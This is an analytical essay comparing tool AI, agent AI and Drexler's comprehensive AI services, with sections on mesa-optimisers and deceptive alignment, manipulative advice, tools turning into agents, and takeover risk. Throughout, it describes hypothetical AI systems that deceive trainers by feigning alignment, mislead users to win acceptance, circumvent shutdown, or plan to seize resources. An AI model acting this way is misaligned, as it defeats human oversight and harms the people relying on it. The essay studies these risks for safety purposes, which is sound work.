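A plan can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a government asks for the cheapest way to stop a river from flooding, and the best-scoring plan leaves the farms downstream without water. If officials noticed, they could reject the plan and ask for one that also protects the farms' water, as Karnofsky would recommend. But if the plan was ten thousand pages of engineering and nobody noticed, the farms would lose their water just as they would if a genie had carried out the plan.

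As with the lorries and the weak bridge, the warning sign is in the plan, so the remedy is to check the plan. Watching the planner for signs of power-seeking would reveal nothing.

### Searches that make plans of their own

Bostrom also worries about what a system might do before it produces an answer. A sophisticated search has to plan its own work, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Bostrom argues that a powerful enough search might find that the best plan begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. Tallinn likewise asked what would stop an oracle from doing damage while it worked on a very hard mathematical question.

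Grace quotes a broader argument that Yudkowsky made some years earlier. He argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it must pick a few good answers from a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky objected that this doesn't show why a powerful search couldn't run as a tool. Grace adds, in her notes for the following week, that a system can pick a rare and apt answer for its accuracy and not for its effect on the world.

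Karnofsky and Grace seem right that search alone does not make a system dangerous. A chess program plans its own work when it decides which moves to examine first, but its options don't include buying more computers. Bostrom's scenario requires both a search that considers actions in the outside world and software that can take those actions. The system Karnofsky sketches has neither, since its data are fixed and it only displays actions. A programmer who wrote such a system line by line could keep it that way.

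Developers train neural networks rather than writing them line by line. The training process changes a huge number of adjustable values until the network does well on some measure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if the trained network contains its own search process.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the searching was done by its designer. The training process is an optimiser, since it searches for a network that scores well. If the network is an optimiser too, they call it a mesa-optimiser.

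The network's internal criterion may differ from the one used in training, which could lead to failures like that of the system that kept collecting shields. For example, an AI rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for red things instead. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

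### When training produces a search

Some tasks don't need an internal search. For instance, a few simple rules are enough to play perfect noughts and crosses. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more useful when a system faces many different situations, and give a simple model to explain why.

Suppose that training can do a total amount of work *P*, spread over *N* situations that each need a different solution. It can spend all of this work on ready-made rules. Or it can spend an amount *f(x)* on building a search that does *x* units of work in whatever situation the system meets. Each situation then benefits from

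(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

units of work. In a made-up example, *P* is 100, and a search that does 10 units of work costs 50 to build.

| Number of situations | Rules only | Rules and search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 35 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 12.5 |

It is better to prepare for each situation in advance when there are two, but with 20 there are so few rules for each that the search is worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model makes questionable simplifications.

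They also suggest that training may favour search because search is compact. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. If training tends to find simple solutions, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze.

By this reasoning, a general question-answering system is a likely place for a search to develop, since people can ask it about almost anything. Many questions will also be about people, who make plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about people's planning could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.

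This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument, which depends on keeping the calculation separate from what the system does with the result. A programmer can write those steps separately, but a trained network may not divide them that way. The plans it displays might come from a search for something other than what the user wanted. In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a network with a different goal works out what its trainers are looking for and provides it to further that goal. It would look like an excellent tool in every test, but it would pose the same danger as an alien agent, even though its makers had set out to build a tool.

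The case for expecting this is mostly theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why learned search might appear in systems more advanced than those of 2019, which they say had not produced dangerous examples. They assume that an internal search would give a system coherent goals, but they admit that this needs more study. A learned search can also be harmless. A network that searches for a path through a maze doesn't necessarily have goals concerning anything outside the maze.

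Possible remedies include training many systems on narrow tasks, as in Drexler's model of AI services, and penalising slow computation, which should favour ready-made rules over search. Bostrom instead thinks that if powerful searches may turn into agents by accident, it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values in a known place where programmers can inspect them. This would help in a system designed that way, but training a network doesn't put its values in a known place, so making it an agent would not by itself make it easier to inspect.

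### Understanding the advice

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky accepts that tool AI might be the best approach but denies that it is as simple as it sounds. He says Karnofsky's sketch has four components that nobody has explained. One understands what the user wants, one predicts the consequences of actions, one finds a good plan without checking every possibility, and one explains the plan to the user.

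Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning component might involve. It took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People couldn't do this by intuition and had to invent new algorithms. A machine that planned better than people would also need to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than running through a list of actions.

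The system's answers may be even harder to explain. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it moved a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible moves. A medical AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that people can understand, but the system would then have to consider how people will react to its words.

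In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that he will certainly die of it soon. The system has predicted that he will despair and kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. This might happen if the system is judged on how accurate its forecasts seem to the patient. A system judged on whether the outcome is good may tell useful lies, and one judged on how happy the patient is may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't think any one of these failures is certain, but he expects every simple criterion to have some such flaw.

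Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) develops the point about explanations. Suppose someone asks a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering, and one of its plans would kill everyone. The plan would be a list of steps, such as running a certain program, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no label saying that it would kill everyone. The user would depend on the tool's summary to know where the steps led, so Armstrong calls the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem".

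Armstrong considers a tool that counts a summary as good if people in the future would agree with it. Its best plan might be to take over the world and rewire people's brains until they agreed. The designers couldn't just choose the best of several summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans really did. They could train the tool on small problems and make spot checks, but he doubts that this would be enough for plans that affect the whole future of humanity.

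His argument is most convincing for plans that nobody can test first. Engineers can check a bridge design with their own calculations, and doctors can try a drug on a few volunteers, so neither has to rely only on the tool's summary. For a plan to remake the world economy, the summary might be nearly all the evidence there is. Grace notes that a preview of a plan helps only if the system can predict which details might bother people. A system whose model of human values has errors it hasn't detected may leave those details out.

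### Choosing plans instead of messages

The system that tells the patient he will die chooses its message according to what will happen when he reads it. Grace points out that a tool could instead choose the plan that would work best if people carried it out, whether or not they were likely to agree to it. Drexler makes the same distinction between advice optimised to produce results and advice optimised to produce results assuming someone accepts it.

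Suppose a tool has found two plans. Plan A is worth 10 to the user and plan B is worth 6. Plan A sounds alarming, so the user will accept it with probability 0.3 if the tool describes it plainly, but 0.9 if the description is misleading. She will accept plan B with probability 0.8. The expected effect of a message is the value of the plan multiplied by the probability that she accepts it.

| Message | Value of plan | Chance of acceptance | Expected effect |
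|---|---|---|---|
| A, described misleadingly | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| A, described plainly | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |

A tool that scores messages by their effect will choose the misleading description of plan A. Banning misleading descriptions would help, but the tool would then recommend plan B without mentioning plan A, even though A is better.

A tool that scores plans by their value will choose A, because 10 is more than 6. This score doesn't depend on the chance of acceptance, so A scores 10 whether the tool describes it honestly or misleads the user. To get a plain description, the designers need a separate standard that rewards accuracy. With that description, the user will turn A down 70% of the time, and the expected effect falls from 9 to 3. Letting her decide may be worth this loss, because the value of 10 is only the tool's estimate and she may have good reasons to disagree.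 Drexler suggests showing people several options with their costs, benefits and risks. With this approach, she would see both plans.

This seems a good answer to the example of the dying patient. Frightening him would not help a tool compare treatments, and if the tool did propose driving him to despair, an accurate description would reveal the plan. But the answer depends on what the score assumes. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the first murder or two, so a tool that predicted this would give higher scores to plans that nobody could stop in time. It would not favor such plans if it scored each plan as though people will complete every step, but its forecasts would then assume unusually obedient people and might be a poor guide to what would really happen.

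Armstrong also warns that the best plan for almost anything might involve using the AI again with fewer restrictions. Scoring plans by their value doesn't prevent this. The designers would have to exclude such plans or make sure that the tool pointed out the extra power those plans would give it.

### Dangers that remain

Choosing plans by their value doesn't help if the tool has misjudged that value. Drexler accepts this, and says that avoiding harmful plans depends on the quality of the options and of their assessments. A tool could recommend the plan that dries out the farms while accurately reporting its own forecast, because the forecast had missed the effect on the farms too. Other experts and other tools could look for such mistakes, but they might miss the same things.

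Training could also bring back the problem of manipulation. If developers reward a system whenever users accept its advice, they select messages by their effect, even if unintentionally. In the example above, a version of the tool that described plan A misleadingly would get three times as many acceptances as an honest one. Drexler expects competition between developers to have a similar effect, since the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the most eye-catching news is often false. He thinks the leading concern will be people using AI to deceive others for profit and power.

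Finally, a tool that works exactly as intended would help people do terrible things. Karnofsky told Tallinn that the tool he himself had proposed would be "an enormously dangerous entity" for this reason. Its owner could ask for designs for superweapons and use them to take control of the world before anyone else had a comparable system. Karnofsky thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people put checks on her, while Tallinn worried that even she might cause a disaster through a bug or an ambiguous question. Accurate descriptions and harmless goals inside the machine would not protect against a malicious user. The remedy would be to control who can use the tool and what they can ask for.

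## Networks of AI services in place of a single agent

Karnofsky's tool was a single program that could plan almost anything. Drexler suggests people could get the same range of abilities from many narrower systems, each doing one kind of job. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. "Comprehensive" replaces the "general" in artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. The model is partly a forecast, based on how developers were already working in 2019, and partly a recommendation. Drexler thinks developers could keep working this way and reach superhuman abilities without building a powerful general agent.

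### General ability without a general agent

New tasks will keep arising that existing narrow systems can't do, however many of them there are. Drexler argues that other services can build a system for each new task, since building one is itself a task. For example, someone who wanted software to inspect bridges would describe the job to a service, which would request clarification where needed and suggest ways of doing it. Other services would then build the inspection system, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Over time, the services together could do any task, although no single service could do them all.

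The services that build other services would also get better. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. These include the work people still do in AI research, so automating them will speed up further advances. By 2017, researchers were already using automated searches to find better neural network designs and training algorithms, although people still chose which kinds of design to search. The argument depends on Drexler's assumption, but anyone who fears a superintelligent agent already accepts something close to it.

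The mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway process like this in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion. Later writers mostly pictured one machine repeatedly rewriting itself. Drexler thinks an explosion could happen without such a machine, because AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing tests. The services doing these jobs could improve the technology very quickly without altering themselves or knowing how to do one another's work. He doesn't think oversight would slow basic research, because people could set the aims and watch the results without taking part in every step. He expects people to be much more closely involved in developing systems that act in the world.

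The picture of a machine rewriting itself also assumes that a system that acts must also learn. People do both at once, but Drexler points out that we apply the word "intelligent" to each separately. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, and an expert who could no longer form new memories might still solve them. AI developers routinely separate learning from acting. A carmaker can pool the experience of a thousand self-driving cars, train new software centrally, test it and send the same fixed copy to every car. The fleet gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one car would. If the developers correct each new kind of mistake as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has about a one in a thousand chance of being the one that makes it.

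In this model, agents are products that AI services can develop. A self-driving car is a limited agent, and services could design many others with stable, bounded jobs. They could also develop a general agent that rewrites itself. Drexler sees little practical use for such an agent, but he expects somebody to build one unless others prevent it, because so many people want to realise the old dream of a general artificial mind.

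### Evolved minds and engineered systems

Drexler supports his charge that even the paperclip maximiser is anthropomorphic by comparing the products of evolution with those of engineering.

| | Evolved systems | Engineered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Separate organisms | Systems of components |
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Origin of each new copy | Birth and growth | Downloading files |
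| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| Skills required | General life skills | Performance of a specific task |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for purpose |
| Changing itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting on the world | Necessary | Optional |

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the contrast with an analogy in *Book Review* (2019), his review of Drexler's report. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build cars, cranes and guns as separate machines. In the same way, evolution had to put all our mental abilities into one brain, together with the drives that kept us alive.

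The last three rows of the table matter most for safety. Animals that took no care to survive left few descendants, so every mind that people have met has a strong interest in staying alive. Software has no such history, so animals' drive to survive is not a good reason to expect the same of AI. This point is less effective against Bostrom, who derives the motive for survival from having a goal that lies in the future. A paperclip maximiser would have that motive even if it had not evolved. The comparison does establish that engineers can choose whether to build something with such a goal.

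People might also build such an agent by accident. Drexler accepts that there are persuasive arguments that some systems would tend to become rational, mind-like agents, but he thinks most possible systems are not close enough to being one for this to happen.

### Why services need not add up to one agent

Drexler thinks there is only an extremely weak case for the idea that a thousand AI services, each harmless on its own, might behave like one superintelligent agent when they work together. He says people who discuss AI safety have widely assumed this.

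Part of his argument concerns a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy a few reasonable conditions, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. The theorem shows that such an agent chooses as though it had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the option with the highest expected utility. This does not imply that any rational AI must be trying to maximise something in the world, as the paperclip maximiser does.

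Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to meet. An agent visibly breaks them only by making choices that no set of utilities could explain, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. An agent that acts only once cannot do this, because if it takes the tea, a utility of 1 for tea and 0 for everything else explains its choice. A system that never acts also meets the conditions, as does one that is indifferent between all outcomes. A translation program that treats each sentence as a separate task can therefore count as perfectly rational, and can know a great deal about the world, without having any plans for it.

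A group of rational agents may not be rational as a group. In a made-up example, three services rank three designs for a van.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Comfort | C | A | B |

Suppose three AI services rank options A, B and C. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the services vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of utilities could explain these results, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A. As Drexler says, there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents. He adds that a client can question one service and then its rival, an option that is hidden if one treats the whole set as a single agent.

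This shows that a set of services need not act as one agent, but not that it won't. A company's employees disagree about many things, yet the company may pursue profit steadily for decades because its managers hire, promote and dismiss people with profit in mind. A network of services might likewise pursue a single result if developers trained the whole network towards it.

### Designing a van

Drexler tries out his model on engineering design because a good design system would need the abilities that worry people. It would have to understand the outside world, make plans and talk to its users. Suppose a company wants an electric delivery van for narrow city streets.

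The company's staff first describe what they want to a service that turns it into a rough concept. Another service turns the concept into a precise specification, including the load, the turning circle and the maximum price. Mistakes at this stage affect everything that follows. For example, if nobody mentions that schoolchildren use the same streets, the specification may not cover what the driver can see just in front of the van.

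Several services then propose designs. Each repeatedly alters a design, simulates it and scores it against the specification, sometimes starting from earlier designs in a shared library. This powerful search can exploit gaps in the test, as the search for an oscillator did when it produced a radio receiver. If the simulator models wet cobbles inaccurately, the van with the best score may skid on real ones.

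Rival services look for faults in the proposals. Critics and proposers could in theory conspire to deceive people, but Drexler thinks this would be difficult, because one honest critic could expose the others. Conspiring would be harder still if there were many systems with different training and information, each answering one question with no memory of earlier ones. Developers would have to arrange these conditions deliberately. Ten critics adapted from the same original model might all miss the same fault, such as the wet cobbles, without conspiring.

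A further service predicts how people would react to each design. Drexler suggests training it on the record of human opinions in news, law, history, fiction and advice columns. It might predict that residents will hate a loud reversing alarm at five in the morning, and it could query a person when a prediction is uncertain. But people sometimes approve of things that harm them or others. They may like a cheap, handsome van whose battery factory poisons a distant river, especially if they don't know about the pollution.

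Finally, managers choose between several designs after seeing the likely costs, benefits and risks of each. Drexler expects senior people to keep decisions like this for themselves, because there is time to think, and to leave emergency braking to software that can react faster than a driver. A busy manager might still approve the first design listed without comparing it with the others.

None of these services is assigned to improve itself or change the world to suit its design, and Drexler expects training for efficiency to discourage such plans. The most likely failures in this example are ordinary oversights, and the remedies are better specifications, more varied critics and tests on real streets.

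### The risks Drexler sees

Drexler accepts that a world of AI services could still be dangerous, because services that can build almost anything could build a general, self-modifying agent. He says such an agent could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. Its goals and warning signs might be the same as those of any other alien agent, but people would have very capable services to help them analyse, monitor and resist it.

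Services could also give malicious people new ways to cause harm, though they could help others detect these people and defend against them. Other harms require no malice. Drexler notes that one person's service may threaten another's business, job, privacy or military security, and that both may have legitimate interests. He also worries about services that please the people they harm. In 2019, companies were already using AI to make games more addictive.

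Job losses and addiction differ from an agent's bid for power in cause, warning signs and remedies. They can happen when a service does exactly what its owner wants. The signs would show up in employment figures or in how people spend their days, and the remedies would be largely political and legal. But Drexler doesn't explain how either would become a global catastrophe. Alexander describes a related concern of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI may be better at pursuing things that are easy to measure, such as clicks and profits, than at providing real value. Services might then strengthen some of society's worst tendencies even without being misused.

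Drexler still worries that connected services may begin to behave like an agent although nobody designed one. Suppose one service sets a company's prices, another lobbies politicians, and a third keeps whichever versions of the first two bring in the most money. After many rounds of selection, the combined system might behave as if it wanted wealth and influence. Testing each service separately would not reveal this, because the cause lies in the connections between them. No sharp line separates agents from other systems, so Drexler wants research on agents to guide the design of services. He thinks people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, present an especially difficult problem.

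Wei Dai, who commented on an online summary of the report, thinks Drexler pays too little attention to the weaknesses of people who mean no harm. Dai would rather ask how to design combinations of people and AI to minimise total risk, because AI may by default make human failings worse. A list of things bad actors might do with AI would leave out much of this.

### Whether one system would do better

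Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote that summary, expects services to arrive before a single system with general abilities, but he expects the single system to outcompete them eventually. Richard Ngo, another researcher, agrees on both points in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that very powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

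One of his reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and his own background knowledge, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote. He can't see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. Shah points out that in computer vision and language processing, researchers had recently got better results by training one network on a whole job, from raw input to final output, than by designing separate parts.

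Drexler answered in an email to Shah that a single system looks simpler only because its workings are hidden, and that it must still do internally whatever the separate services would have to do. He also argues in his report that training on one task can leave gaps. A system trained only on road data might have seen very few examples of a child chasing a ball, while a separate service trained to understand people would have learned about this from playgrounds.

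Neither reply fully answers the objection. Ngo accepts that a general system may have parts, but he doubts that people are clever enough to work out the best ones, so he expects systems that develop their own divisions during training to do better. He notes that if "services" covered any useful computation, the lobes of a brain might count too, and that this would not make the whole brain safe. The example of the child is a good argument for broad training, but one large network could be trained broadly too.

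Developers could also combine the two approaches. One reader of Shah's summary imagined a language service that supports a translator, a spelling corrector and other systems, and improves using the errors they send back. Shah agreed that this was possible but expected the shared service to become harder for people to interpret. That would weaken one of the model's main safety advantages, people's ability to monitor what passes between services.

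Shah also questions how much safety comes from separating learning and acting. A system with access to a memory might learn or make plans while in use, even if its developers released it as a fixed copy. He also worries that a mesa-optimiser could develop inside a service.

Alexander wonders whether some abilities can exist without agency. An AI system planning a country's defence against nuclear attack would have few past examples to learn from, so it would need something like common sense. It might acquire this by practising in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised by playing against itself. But he suspects that such training could also produce agent-like drives, as evolution did. A capable system may also have to decide what to attend to, what to read and whom to consult. Drexler replies that a system can learn human-like skills without human-like goals, and that developers can apply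 those skills to limited tasks. He concedes that open-ended training of this kind carries its own risks.

### Who coordinates the services

A large collection of services is useful only if someone or something can choose the right ones for each task. Ngo thinks a service able to do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to manage long, complicated plans. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. He guesses that Drexler would divide this service into smaller ones too, which would return them to their disagreement about how well such work can be divided.

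Dai asks what would prevent even a bounded planning service from producing a dangerous plan. If someone asked for a plan to cure cancer, it might propose one that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might interfere. Shah replies that the deception would be part of the plan, not a goal of the planner. He thinks this is easier to deal with but admits he can't really say why. One reason is that people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. But Dai imagines a hurried developer who removes the human reader and connects the planner directly to a system that carries out its plans.

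Drexler also discusses cancer, in response to the paper *The Value Learning Problem*, which suggests that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one job for one system. Different services would develop techniques, run experiments and assess proposals, and the law would still require human oversight of work such as clinical trials. This is a convincing account of how a hospital or drug company might use AI. Dividing the work this way wouldn't stop Dai's developer, but if safe development is nearly as fast, Drexler would call unsafe development a risk from bad actors.

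People might also remove themselves from decision-making for ordinary business reasons. Ngo argues that a company doesn't need a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. He expects the company's separate systems to merge into one, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and thinks it more relevant than other threats. However, Drexler's report argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

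### A head start

Drexler hopes that people will have superhuman services before anyone has a superhuman general agent, so that they can use the services to strengthen their defences before they face one. Dai doubts they would have that time, since somebody could assemble an agent from the services, or use them to design one, as soon as they were available. Shah offers one reason to expect a delay. The training methods of the time produced systems that worked towards results within a limited period, and it was unclear how to train one to plan for the very long term. Even with a delay, the defenders would have to obtain the services first. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thinks it plausible that relatively responsible organisations would develop the services well before anyone else, but he calls this one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

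Ngo agrees that a network of services is much less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. He concludes, with less confidence than in his other claims, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. He allows that the conclusion could change if risks from services were much easier to reduce. He also expects unified agents to overtake services eventually and doesn't trust governments to cooperate well enough to prevent people from building them.

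### After language models

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. By 2023, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. That year, Drexler accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that fitting general abilities into one system would be too complicated, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them despite having less need for them. On this point, the evidence has favoured Shah and Ngo. Alexander's 2019 observation that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs has also become a weaker guide to the future.

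Drexler still thought his model fitted the facts quite well, because companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. A general system can fill a narrow role, just as a doctor with a broad education can spend the day reading X-rays. But the same system can fill other roles, and Drexler acknowledged that a language model with no goals of its own could still play an agent planning to conquer the world. Such a service is no longer limited by a lack of ability, so its limits depend on how people train and use it. Drexler expected careless, malicious or power-seeking people to be the main threat.

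His later essays, in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, keep the idea of specialisation but apply it to roles. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, describes being a generalist as one more specialised role. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, says that people will need advanced AI to make AI safe but won't have to trust it. Drexler also wrote more about international strategy, arguing that deep uncertainty about military AI makes cooperation a better route to security than trying to win an arms race.

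In November 2025 Drexler returned to the comparison with evolution in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, arguing that people should change their default expectations of AI once they understand how it differs from evolved intelligence. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who cites Drexler, similarly distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have fixed drives that persist in every situation, including a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while computer programs have narrow targets that depend on the context. Boudry says that existing AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. This fairly describes a chatbot waiting for a question, but a system that someone has told to make as much money as possible and left running already has a goal from its owner, so it doesn't need evolved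 drives.

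## Why tools get turned into agents

A company can turn a tool that only displays its plans into an agent by letting it carry them out and leaving it running. The essayist Gwern thinks people will keep doing this because agents are faster and more intelligent than tools. Drexler thinks people will have little reason to do it for the decisions that matter most.

### The person in the way

A tool's answer has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this delay becomes a bigger disadvantage as the AI improves. If a person spends 10 minutes approving each job, for example, those 10 minutes become a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster.

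| Time the AI takes | Time the person takes | Total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 times |

The person takes the same amount of time in every row. Removing her makes little difference when the AI is slow, but when the AI takes one minute, it cuts the time for each job to an eleventh. A company might accept somewhat worse decisions than hers in exchange for that much speed.

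Gwern applies this reasoning to high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement in the software can make the firm more than twice as fast. A firm that leaves people out of these decisions gains an advantage, but its staff may be unable to work out what has gone wrong before the losses become large. Gwern isn't surprised that this happened at Knight Capital.

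People who use a tool can also make its results worse. In advanced chess, people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess is an easy case for removing people, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

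Even an organisation that wants to keep people involved may struggle to do so. The US Air Force had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without properly checking them. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to remain because people want results, ideally without doing the work themselves, just as someone who asks for directions would ideally arrive without having to drive.

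### Learning by acting

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data and experiments. For example, an image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would benefit if it could request more photos of cats.

Choosing tests well can save a lot of work. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a part fails. They would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures to find it to within a degree. If they start at 500 degrees and always test the middle of the remaining range, each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε if the tests are random, but only like log(1/ε) if they are well chosen. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem and mentions gains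 of 50% or more in more realistic experiments.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of data. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a recording of its movements might contain no successes. A system that can try a movement, see how close it came and try again has a much better chance of learning. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

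Gwern also counts choices inside a calculation, such as which parts of a sentence to focus on or how long to work on a hard question, as actions. This makes the argument very broad but less worrying, because a network that chooses which photo to study next isn't trying to change anything in the world, and AlphaGo's experiments were all moves on a board. Developers can also let a system explore during training and then release a fixed copy with a narrow job, as Drexler recommends. The argument is stronger when a system has to act outside the computer to get useful data, for instance by trying out ways of selling on real customers.

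### A tool that recommends itself

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that good advice could lead to the same result without any competition. Suppose a tool looks for the best way to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

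A plan that would turn a tool into an agent may not be obvious. A shopkeeper who asks how to sell her winter coats might get a sensible list of steps, including one that connects the software to her website so it can change the prices every hour. Armstrong adds that a plan could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so reliably, that it indirectly becomes an agent.

A tool may recommend a plan that turns it into an agent simply because the plan scores well. Armstrong describes the tool as motivated to make people do this, but his argument holds without that assumption. The plan may even be good advice, and a human consultant might recommend the same software.

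One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would not create an agent that keeps going, because that would go against its instructions. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, and somebody who followed the plan could still turn the tool into an agent. The objector answered that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps searches only through routes, while a planner that searches through anything its owner could do might recommend that the owner turn it into an agent.

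Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This seems to be the most realistic version of the worry. The shopkeeper might let the tool change prices every hour in January and pay suppliers automatically in March, without deciding that she wanted an agent.

### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares gave a different reason to expect more agent-like systems. AI at the time was bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and didn't seem to want very much. Soares claimed these were more or less the same fact.

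He was using "want" to describe behaviour, not feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

Soares thinks long tasks require this kind of behaviour because the world is too complicated to plan for in full. A biologist can't plan for every possible experimental result. She has to keep changing her methods while keeping the same aim, because she would never finish if she took up a new aim after every setback.

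Soares also claimed, with even less argument by his own account, that an AI might hold on to a different target from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. If an AI had the wrong target, an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to get around.

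Paul Christiano objected that a system could be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. One can test this by asking it about Y instead. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out what actions lead to, which doesn't depend on wanting X. Christiano didn't think surprises along the way made much difference, because someone could ask the question again after each one.

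The biologist could use such a system by asking it what to do after each experiment. Together they might pursue a cure for years, overcoming one obstacle after another, so in Soares's sense the pair would want the cure. The same would be true if a simple program replaced the biologist, asking the questions and carrying out the answers. But the aim would come from the program's instructions, and anyone who could edit those instructions could change the aim. Christiano pointed out that arguments for catastrophe rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and success at long tasks doesn't show that people are unable to do so.

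Christiano seems right that these are two different kinds of wanting. This is only partly reassuring, because the simple program is much like the loop that Tallinn worried about, and whoever wrote it could choose a terrible X. Training a model on long tasks might also give it a fixed target of its own, as Soares feared. Whether that happens depends on how the training works, not on how we define "want".

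### Decisions that people might keep

In a 2019 report, Drexler disputes the common view that general, self-improving agents would be too valuable for people to resist building. He sees no reason why competition alone would require a general agent that directs itself. Military and economic competitors want particular results from AI, such as a disarmed opponent or a proved theorem, and no single result requires every possible ability.

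Drexler's view conflicts with Gwern's less than it seems to. Gwern is writing about any AI that acts on its own, while Drexler argues against general agents that rewrite themselves. Drexler's services include self-driving cars, and he accepts that competition will push people to let AI control actions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He calls such decisions tactical.

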